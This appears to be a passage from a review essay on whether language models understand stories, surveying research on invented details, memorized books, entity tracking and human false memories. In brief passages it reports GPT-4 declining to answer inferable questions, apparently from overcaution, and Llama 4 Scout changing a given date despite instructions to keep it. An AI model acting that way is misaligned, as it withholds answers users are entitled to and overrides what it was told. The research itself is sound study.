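Du and colleagues gave models three short extracts from a novel instead of the whole book, and let them reply that a question was unanswerable. Models that made more errors when they did answer tended to get more questions right overall, which the researchers attribute to lucky guesses. Such a guess agrees with the novel but has no support in the extracts, so whether an answer is supported depends on which text counts as the passage.

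### Memorized books

Models can recall much more of a famous book than of an obscure one. In *OWL* (2025), models had to identify the book a passage came from or fill in a character's missing name. They did well on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but scored close to zero on some less prominent works.

Text that a model has memorized can also look invented. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compares text recovered from a model with a copy of the first Harry Potter book. The two matched closely, apart from formatting and British spellings, but one line seemed made up. Hagrid says "I'll be takin' Sirius his bike back" in the model's version, whereas in the copy he says he had best get a flying motorcycle away. The researchers found that editions printed before 2004 have the model's line.

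If someone gave that model the newer edition and asked what Hagrid planned to do with the motorcycle, the answer "return it to Sirius" would be unsupported. Its source would be identifiable, though, which makes it more like the glass slipper in an altered *Cinderella* than the note in the backpack.

Researchers can check for such memories before they use a story. *ANIMASK* (2026) ran five tests on each of its stories with six models:

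- identify the work from its first 300 words
- fill in a character's name in a 50-word passage
- continue a 60-word extract word for word
- predict the ending from the title and a description of the setup
- say whether the title, author and place of publication are familiar

A model can answer correctly without remembering the story. Some warnings came from names that any model could guess, and an ending may be predictable because it is typical of the genre. The researchers reviewed every warning by hand and replaced one story because its names were too easy to guess.

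A strong link between recall and accuracy can be hard to interpret. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), the models that reproduced more riddles word for word also solved more of them (correlation 0.88 across nine models). The paper interprets this as a sign of retrieval. But larger models tend to be better at both memorizing and reasoning, so a correlation across nine models isn't enough to tell whether they retrieved the answers or reasoned their way to them.

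### Altered stories and contradicted facts

Changing a well-known story makes the passage contradict what a model has memorized. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) gave GPT-4o and two related models out-of-copyright mystery novels and short stories and asked them to name the culprit. In some versions, he swapped the characters' names or replaced them with those of Harry Potter characters or film stars.

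GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were both right about 83% of the time overall. Swapping the names lowered accuracy. The effect of famous names is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports a drop in accuracy with them, while its results section reports higher accuracy with them than with the swapped names. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a review of such tests, puts the drop in accuracy from new names at only about 1–3%.

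If a model loses little accuracy when a story's characters are renamed, that is good evidence that it takes the names from the text. For example, if a version of "A Case of Identity" called the stepfather Ron Weasley, a model that answered "Ron Weasley" could only have got the name from the prompt. But it could still have remembered that the stepfather did it, then looked up his new name. Testing whether the model follows the plot requires changing the culprit and the clues to match.

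Fang and colleagues rewrote the evidence in factual passages to contradict what models had probably memorized. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by about 30%. Replacing the evidence with a random alternative lowered scores less, which suggests that conflict with memory contributed to the drop. Clumsy rewriting may also have contributed, since the rest of a long passage can contradict the changed sentences.

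A newer study, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any such conflict. Nine open-weight models were given short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and told to write the facts out as sentences. Some lists were true, some had the wrong names or dates, and some used fictional names. A judge model rated the sentences' faithfulness to the lists from 1 to 5. Sentences written from the false lists scored only 0.05 points lower than those from the true lists, and sentences from the fictional lists scored 0.03 lower.

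The result depended too much on the choice of judge. With a different judge, whose ratings agreed less well with human ratings, the penalty for false lists was 0.18. A researcher using only that judge might have reported a clear conflict between memory and input.

When a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout changed the year to 1620, the correct date, despite instructions to preserve every value exactly. Such corrections were too rare to change the averages much, unlike in Fouilhé and colleagues' test with false claims about capitals. The tasks may explain the difference, since writing out a list means copying it, while a question about a capital is also a request for a fact the model has learned.

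One of Kochelka and colleagues' results seems to matter more for stories. Small models added unsupported information to 12.8% of their outputs when they had classified the list as fictional, and to 3.6% when they had classified it as factual. Much of this gap may reflect a difference between Tiny Aya and the other two small models, rather than a tendency to invent more when a list is classified as fictional. The models classified the lists no better than chance, and Tiny Aya labeled 78% of them fictional, while another model labeled only 1% that way.

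Another approach, described in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), is to train models on anonymized text so that they learn language without learning facts about particular people and places. Without passages, one such model with 1.7 billion weights answered 1.8% of the questions in SQuAD, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary version. With passages, the models' confidence matched their accuracy better. Such a model has to depend on the passage for its facts, but it could still invent a note in Neila's bag, because anonymizing names doesn't remove the general expectation that bags contain things like notes.

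### Keeping track of a story

At the start of the bag story, nobody knows what the bag contains. After Neila opens it, she knows and Juanita doesn't. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that a single question at the end tests only the last of these states. The study tries to read the full sequence of states from a model's activations, and uses a program to work out the correct state after every sentence. In one story, some milk starts in an unknown place, moves with Mary while she carries it, and stays in the garden when she leaves.

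A program that decodes the activations can combine evidence from several sentences, so it may itself be doing some of the tracking. The researchers therefore compared decoders that use the whole story with decoders limited to the text so far.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested entity tracking by looking only at readers' answers. In their stories, someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a box, a bag and a drawer. The reader then says where one object ended up. People were right 75% of the time when they answered in their own words and 79% when they chose between two answers. They had 40 seconds to read each story and did worse as the number of objects and moves grew.

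Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion weights each, made almost no errors at any level. Even a model with 410 million weights reached human accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a right and a wrong continuation. Guessing between the two would have been right half the time.

The researchers also replaced ordinary objects with nonsense words, such as "kel" for "key", or with unlikely things, such as a volcano or happiness. The models gave these stories far lower probabilities, which shows that they detected the odd words, but their accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points. Learned expectations about where keys usually go can't explain that result, so the answers must have depended on the events in the story.

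However, these tests only asked where an object was, not what a container held. Models answered with one word or chose between two continuations, so they could not have answered that the bag held a vest and a note.

Good answers also don't show that a model keeps a running record. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used short texts about seven numbered boxes, with instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, at the point where it was about to name a box's contents. The classifiers were right nearly 90% of the time about whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box (chance was about 50%), but less than 30% of the time about which of all the boxes held an object (chance was about 12%).

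The researchers conclude that the model doesn't update a record as it reads, but gathers the relevant facts when the question arrives. A classifier's failure to find a record is weaker evidence than a success would be, because the record could exist in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The conclusion is still plausible, since a language model can access the entire prompt when it answers and so doesn't need to keep a record.

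Gathering facts at the end caused specific errors. The model seemed to mark a removed object as gone from every box, not just the one it had left. The researchers predicted that this would cause errors in three situations and tested each one.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it; another box still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
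| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The percentages show how often the models wrongly left the object out. Erasing the mark from CodeLlama's activations restored the object in 66% of the failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the order of events also matters. Both models are from 2024 or earlier.

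In all these errors, the model loses something that the text mentions. In other tracking errors, it puts an object in the wrong place, such as the towel in the closet after Neila has moved it to the cabinet. Inventing a note that the story never mentions is a different kind of mistake, because the text contains no note for a model to retrieve. A model could correctly record that the bag holds only one vest and still write "and a note". The invented note alone is therefore poor evidence of a failure to track.

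### Whether text alone can connect words to things

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often use "grounding" for reference, the connection between a word and what it stands for. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared a system that handles only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols. He argued that some words must connect to the world through perception.

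Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It might manage small talk, but if an islander met a bear and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus would have no useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

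In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen made the case that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm", because they belong to a community that uses the word for those trees. A model that learned the word from people's writing might refer to elms in the same way. Two questions are in dispute, and tests of reading can't settle either: whether a speaker can inherit reference from others without any contact of its own with the thing referred to, and whether a language model belongs to the community in the required sense.

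The argument about systems trained only on text also applies to fewer models than it once did. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the most powerful models also process images. This may or may not amount to perception.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a case where a lack of perception may have affected reading. In a 2023 test by Tomer Ullman, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 said that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues found that models often corrected such errors when the story spelled out what transparency implies. The models may have made these errors because they had read about transparent bags but never seen one. But adding text often fixed the errors, which suggests that words could supply what was missing.

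Reference matters less for a self-contained story. Neila's bag doesn't exist, so a human reader, like a model, has to rely on the text and general knowledge. Drożdż and Heilbron use nonsense words such as "kel", which refer to nothing. But if the story says that Lila moved the kel to the drawer, it still supports "the drawer" as the right answer to where the kel is.

A model with a firmer connection to the world could still invent the note. A robot that had packed hundreds of real bags might expect to find notes in them, so it might be more likely to invent one for Neila's bag.

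## Whether invented details show a failure of comprehension

When a model adds a note to a story that has none, it is tempting to conclude that the model didn't understand the story. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A reader who understands a story keeps track of what it says.
2. Such a reader does not report things that the story doesn't say.
3. Language models do report such things.
4. So language models do not understand stories.

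The conclusion is broader than the first three steps support. At most, an invented note shows that one model failed to understand one story. GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in about 7% of its answers in Ma and colleagues' test, and the argument doesn't apply to the other answers. The argument also treats understanding as all or nothing, although someone can work out what Juanita expects to find in the bag and still be wrong about what else was in it.

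A more careful version replaces "does not report" with "rarely reports". Suppose people who understand a story and have it in front of them almost never add an object to it, while a model with the same text often does. The most likely explanation might then be that the model doesn't distinguish the details in this story from those common in similar stories, and making that distinction is a basic part of reading. This version depends on how often people invent details and on whether anything besides poor understanding could explain the model's inventions.

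The first step is well supported for people. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1993 experiment by Albrecht and O'Brien in which readers noticed at once when a sentence conflicted with something much earlier in a story, even though it fitted the sentence just before it. The earlier information must still have been available to them. A language model might instead gather the relevant facts when a question arrives, as Tang and colleagues concluded about CodeLlama. It would be odd to deny that a reader understands a story just because it looks up every answer, so "keeps track" should mean only that the reader can tell what the story says.

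### What people add from memory

In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which English readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, from memory. According to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024), the story became shorter, more coherent and closer to what the tellers expected as it passed from person to person. One teller turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts", an invented detail that makes the story easier to follow.

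Attempts to repeat part of Bartlett's work failed until Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely. People recalled the story after 15 minutes, a week and, if the researchers could still reach them, six months. The share of distorted material grew with the delay, and at long delays people also added new statements. But *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett also recorded some impressively accurate recall, and argues that his experiments don't show memory to be inherently unreliable.

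Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, measured additions more exactly. They studied scripts, people's shared expectations about routine activities such as going to the doctor. In one of their stories, John feels ill and decides to see his doctor. He checks in with the receptionist, looks through some magazines, undresses when the nurse asks him to, and gets a prescription. The story leaves out many of the usual steps.

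Eighteen students read 18 stories of this kind, spent 20 minutes on another task, and then wrote down what they remembered. When they had read only one story based on a script, they wrote down an average of 4.2 actions for it, and 19% of these were in the script but not in the story. The figure rose to 31% when they had also read a parallel story, such as one about Bill's visit to the dentist.

In a second experiment, 45 students rated each sentence from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had). The table gives the average ratings.

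| Stories read from the same script | Actions in the story | Script actions not in the story | Other false actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The students confidently rejected most of the other false actions but were unsure about script actions they had never read. After two or three similar stories, they leaned towards thinking they had read them.

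Some of these false memories, however, are correct inferences rather than invented details. The story doesn't say that John arrived at the doctor's office, but he couldn't have checked in without arriving. A student who remembers reading about his arrival misremembers the text but is right about what happened. But someone who remembers the nurse taking his blood pressure has added something the story leaves open.

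The note in the backpack is another kind of case, because no routine requires one. It most resembles the few recalled actions that came from neither the story nor the script. People recalled fewer than 0.4 of these per story, and about 40% of them only summarized several steps, such as "She heated some water" for part of making coffee. The rest made up roughly one in twenty of all recalled actions. People who had understood these simple stories therefore occasionally added unexpected things.

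Understanding a story can even contribute to errors in recalling it. In *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, Owens, Bower and Black (1979) had people read about a character's dull activities. Readers who also knew what the character was worried about, such as an unwanted pregnancy, distorted many of the actions when they later recalled them. They knew of a motive that connected the actions, so their mistakes are hard to explain as a failure to make sense of the story.

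People also add things to lists of words. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, they study words such as "rest", "doze", "slumber" and "dream", but not the theme word, "sleep". In one version, people later claimed to recognize 70% of the missing theme words. *Bartlett revisited* reports that when such lists passed from person to person, people recalled about as many missing theme words at each step but fewer and fewer of the words that had been on the list, so the false words made up a growing share. The share of invented material can therefore rise just because accurate material is lost.

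### Models on the same kinds of test

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the DRM task to six open-weight models. The first message contained 12 lists, and 168 further messages each asked whether a word had appeared in them. The largest model in each of three families correctly rejected 99–100% of the missing theme words, compared with 30% for people.

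Smaller models did worse. Gemma 2 9B accepted a fifth of the missing theme words but none of the unrelated ones. It made the same kind of mistake people do, even though the lists were still in its prompt. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of both kinds, so its errors look more like a general tendency to answer yes.

Breithaupt and colleagues compared how people and ChatGPT retell stories. Online volunteers wrote 116 short stories, and each story passed through a chain of three people who retold it in their own words. ChatGPT received the same instructions, with a separate account for each retelling. At every step, 55–60% of the words and concepts in the human versions were new. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in its first retelling and changed them little after that.

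A retelling with fewer invented details can still miss the point of a conversation. In one story, a lonely man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild likes to talk politics with his neighbors, who say they have work to do. By the third human retelling, the grandson is ill and the couple fight about politics, neither of which was in the original. ChatGPT added no such events, but it reported that the neighbors declined "due to work", missing that work was an excuse. The human retellings did no better, since they dropped the neighbors altogether.

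The 55–60% figure is not a rate of invention, because people who retell a story in their own words will use new words for the same events. The researchers grouped synonyms together for concepts, but this removes only some of these new words. The people also had to remember the story, whereas ChatGPT had it in its prompt.

Newer models remember far more than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model repeated lists of 20 without error. The models also scored near the maximum at reproducing a short story in as much detail as possible. A program scored each retelling by how close its overall meaning was to the original. An otherwise perfect retelling with an added note might lose very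 little, so the scores don't show how often the models or the people invented details.

### With the passage in view

The same objection applies to most of the human evidence. The students had to remember what they had read about John, but a model has the whole story in its prompt when it answers, so forgetting can't explain the model's additions in the way it can explain the students'. De Langis and colleagues call their comparison of human and model memory "inherently flawed".

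This reply is largely right. Bartlett's readers and the DRM task show that people who have understood a text sometimes add to it, but not that they do so when they can look back at it. A comparison between people and models is fair only if both can look back at the text or neither can.

Wang and colleagues tried the first approach. They let a model read the material and write up to four notes, then made it answer from the notes alone. Its scores moved closer to people's on several tasks, especially short-term ones such as repeating digits, but it made different mistakes, often leaving off the end of a list. When the researchers instead reminded the models that people have limited memory, the models tended to change one or two digits in the middle, and 87% of their wrong lists had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. Models can therefore score similarly to people but forget in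 different ways. To test the argument about comprehension, researchers would also have to count the details that people and note-taking models add to a story.

The second approach is closer to how people read a contract. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and models short written stories and asked whether somebody had said something they should not have. In the neutral versions, nothing suggested that the speaker had blundered out of ignorance.

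| Reader | Reported an inappropriate remark in the neutral stories |
|---|---|
| People | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% |

The stories were so short that forgetting is unlikely to explain the human answers. But the question suggests that somebody may have said something wrong, and readers can reasonably disagree about what is rude. Agreeing that a remark was inappropriate also takes less invention than adding an object to a bag. Still, people sometimes found an offense where a story gave little reason for one, and GPT-4 did so about as often. The much higher rates for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B are harder to justify.

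### What a reader can do and what it answers

The argument also works only if invented details come from a lack of understanding. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A person who can multiply may still write that seven times eight is 54.

Strachan and colleagues found such a gap in GPT-4, although it led the model to abstain rather than invent details. In one of their stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't make this clear, which they marked wrong. When they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time on stories of this type. It could evidently draw the inference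 but often didn't commit to it. The researchers suggest that training to reduce hallucinations may have made it too cautious.

LLaMA2-70B answered nearly every question on the original test correctly and outscored the human participants, but the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers wrote stories hinting that the speaker did know, LLaMA2's answers did not differ reliably from its answers to the neutral versions. Its high score may have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. Correct answers are therefore no more reliable than invented details as evidence of whether a model understood a story.

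*Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, by Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2025), used a broader test of reading, the Discourse Comprehension Test. The test was designed for patients who may have trouble understanding connected speech or text. Its stories are kept private, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on them. Each story is about 200 words long and has eight yes-or-no questions. Half are about things the story states and half about things it implies, and each half covers both main ideas and details.

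GPT-4 answered 82 of 88 questions correctly and replied to the other six that the story didn't give the answer. The researchers scored these six replies as either half right or wrong. The table compares GPT-4 with 40 adults who had no brain damage. The last figure in the implied row is calculated from the published counts.

| Questions | People | GPT-4, half credit for abstaining | GPT-4, no credit |
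|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Stated | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implied | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant under either scoring method. For implied questions, whether GPT-4 comes out ahead depends on the scoring method. GPT-4 would have earned half credit on average by guessing, and the people, who always answered yes or no, may well have guessed at times. People also heard the stories and couldn't look back at them, which gave GPT-4 an advantage on details.

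The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could draw ordinary inferences from unfamiliar stories. It is much weaker evidence about invented details, because a model that answers yes or no has little chance to add any. GPT-4 did add about three comments of its own per story, which Shultz and colleagues found appropriate.

They also asked for summaries that mentioned main ideas the stories left unstated. GPT-4 produced 54 further inferences from 11 stories, which they treated as signs of understanding. An annotator using Ding and colleagues' support labels might have classed some of these inferences as fabricated. Drawing inferences and inventing details both go beyond the text, and a reader who draws many inferences has more chances to invent details.

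### Contradictions that models fail to report

An invented detail would be a clearer case of failed performance if the model's activations showed signs of a problem that its answer didn't reflect. De Langis and colleagues tested this with contradictions, using 25 pairs of stories. They took 18 pairs from earlier research on human readers and wrote the other seven with help from Claude. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions. She is a strict vegetarian in the first, while nothing about her conflicts with the order in the second, and the two are otherwise almost identical.

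The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to tell the coherent stories from the incoherent ones. They applied these probes at the end of the sentence that could contain the conflict and at the end of the story. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

| Model | Probe at the conflict | Probe at the end | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
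|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, with reasoning | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated coherent and incoherent stories almost the same, although a probe could usually distinguish them using the model's activations. Llama 3.1 70B did much better but still rated the incoherent stories above the middle of the scale. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether each story was coherent didn't solve the problem.

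Defenders of comprehension can argue that the probes show the models contained information about the conflict. Opponents can reply that a reader who understands a story should be able to use such information, and these models often did not. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected surprise rather than inconsistency, since a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both surprising and inconsistent. The probes also had an easier task, because they were applied to the relevant sentence, whereas the models had to judge the whole story.

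The models were more sensitive to events that didn't suit a setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than to behavior that conflicted with a character's traits. People's reading times did not differ significantly between the two kinds of story. A reader can tell from general knowledge that old jeans are out of place at a formal restaurant, but can only learn from the story that a character named Mary is a vegetarian. The result fits the suspicion that the models relied more on general expectations than on the story, though there were only 10 stories about settings and 15 about traits.

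The reasoning models also sometimes invented conflicts when looking for contradictions in the story. For example, Qwen3 8B described it as odd that a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks.

The study is less directly relevant to the note in the backpack, because the note doesn't conflict with anything in the story. A model could detect every contradiction and still add the note. De Langis and colleagues mention a closer case from work by Schuster and Linzen. After a sentence such as "I doubt Michael baked a cake", some models continued with "It's in the oven", as if the cake existed. That mistake concerns what exists in the story, so it is better evidence of poor comprehension than adding an object that the story doesn't rule out.

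### Plot holes

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice contradictions in longer stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. They had language models pick a fact from the first part of a story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first part to the rewritten remainder, so the later events contradicted the beginning. At least three people checked each altered story, and the final set contains 207 altered and 207 unaltered stories.

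A model had to decide whether a story contained a contradiction and, if so, mark the sentences responsible. The first score in the table counts correct yes-or-no answers. The second also requires the model to mark the right sentences when there is a contradiction. The human scores come from nine English majors who worked on a sample of 50 stories. The longer stories were a separate set of 200, each between 1,200 and 4,000 words.

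| Reader | Short stories, verdict | Short stories, verdict and sentences | Longer stories, verdict | Longer stories, verdict and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
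| English majors | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as the students. The difference between the two scores shows how often a reader correctly reported a contradiction but pointed to the wrong place. For Claude, the difference was 9 percentage points on the short stories and 21 on the longer ones, and for Llama it reached 37. A test that recorded only the verdict would have counted those answers as correct.

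Students also tended to overlook something, while models more often reported problems that weren't there, for instance by mistaking a character's bluff for a contradiction or miscounting who was still alive. In one story, a character says he won't try any suit more than once and then tries several suits. Claude called this a contradiction, although the character never tries the same suit twice. Such a mistake is a better sign of misunderstanding than an invented note, because Claude had the relevant statement but misread what it ruled out.

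The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that models from early 2025 and before had trouble following longer stories. It doesn't show that people would have done much better on those stories, since the students read only the short ones. A reader can also miss a contradiction and still understand the plot well. Sclar and colleagues mention David Lewis's example of Dr. Watson, whose war wound is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories. Arthur Conan Doyle lost track of the wound, but it would be strange to say that he didn't understand his own stories.

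The researchers also ran their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check, on 200 fairy tales and on model-written summaries of them. It flagged contradictions in 31% of the original tales and in at least 45% of the summaries. The high figure for the originals suggests that some of these may be false alarms. In one summary, a dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases a prince, because the model left out the part where his brothers wake him. Sclar and colleagues call this a clear contradiction, but many readers would infer that the dragon woke up.

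### General limits or surface association

Ma and colleagues kept hallucinations separate from "true failures" of theory of mind. They attribute hallucinations to the general limits of language models rather than to an inability to reason about beliefs. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model that adds a note to a backpack hasn't made a mistake about what anyone believes. Turbo also had no true failures on the Smarties stories, where it hallucinated most.

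Even if inventing details is a general problem, it is still relevant to comprehension. If a model confuses the contents of a story with what usually happens in stories, it could make the same mistake about characters' beliefs, objects or the terms of a lease. Treating the problem as separate from theory of mind protects a claim about theory of mind but leaves open whether the model understands what it reads.

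The opposing view is that invented details also show how a model produces its correct answers. If "note" came from the things people usually keep in backpacks, then the correct answer "a plate" might have come from an association with labels, or with the many published versions of the test, rather than from understanding what Juanita knows. Strachan and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Language models did badly when researchers slightly changed false-belief stories, for example by making the containers transparent, and so did the GPT models in their own study. But 757 people also took these altered tests and failed half of the variations. Failure on an altered story can show that a reader relies on shallow associations only if people who understand the story pass.

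Other results also count against the idea that association explains everything. Models in Drożdż and Heilbron's study could keep track of nonsense objects such as a "kel", which have no usual place. In support of association, Gemma 2 9B wrongly identified theme words as part of a list in its prompt. A single answer could involve both retrieval and association. In "a vest and a note", the model may have retrieved the vest from the story and added the note because notes are common. The invented detail is evidence about how the model produced that detail, but it doesn't show that the model produced the correct one in the same way.

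### One invention, a rate and a pattern

A single invented detail shows that a model can add something the story doesn't support, even with the story in its prompt. That is reason enough to check the model's other answers. How much the error reveals about comprehension depends on how often readers who understand the story make the same mistake.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that readers who understand short stories invent a detail in 2% of their answers and readers who don't understand them do so in 10%. If a reader is equally likely to be either kind, one invention raises the chance that the reader doesn't understand to about 83%, because the mistake is five times as common among such readers. Each answer without an invention then lowers that chance slightly, and 20 of them, if the answers are independent, bring it down to about 48%. If readers who understand also invented details 10%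 of the time, an invention wouldn't change the chance at all.

A rate from many answers is more useful, but it needs a human rate for comparison. Neither study provides one, because Ma and colleagues tested no people and Bower and colleagues' figures come from people who no longer had the text. Without that comparison, a rate can show which of two models invents more details under the same conditions and roughly how often a user should expect them, but not why they occur. A model might reach 7% by misreading a few stories badly, or by reading them all well but occasionally continuing a story when its prompt asks it to complete a paragraph.

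Comparing the model's answers across conditions can separate these explanations. If the inventions disappear when the model is asked a direct question instead of being given a paragraph to complete, it probably treated the paragraph as a request for more story. If they occur mostly in stories where the model also confuses who saw what, poor comprehension becomes the better explanation. Researchers could also give the model the story again in a new conversation and ask, "Does the story mention a note?" A model that reliably answers no, but still adds a note when it describes the backpack, can identify what the story contains but fails to use that information when it writes. If it answers yes and quotes a sentence that isn't there, the case for a failure of comprehension is much stronger.
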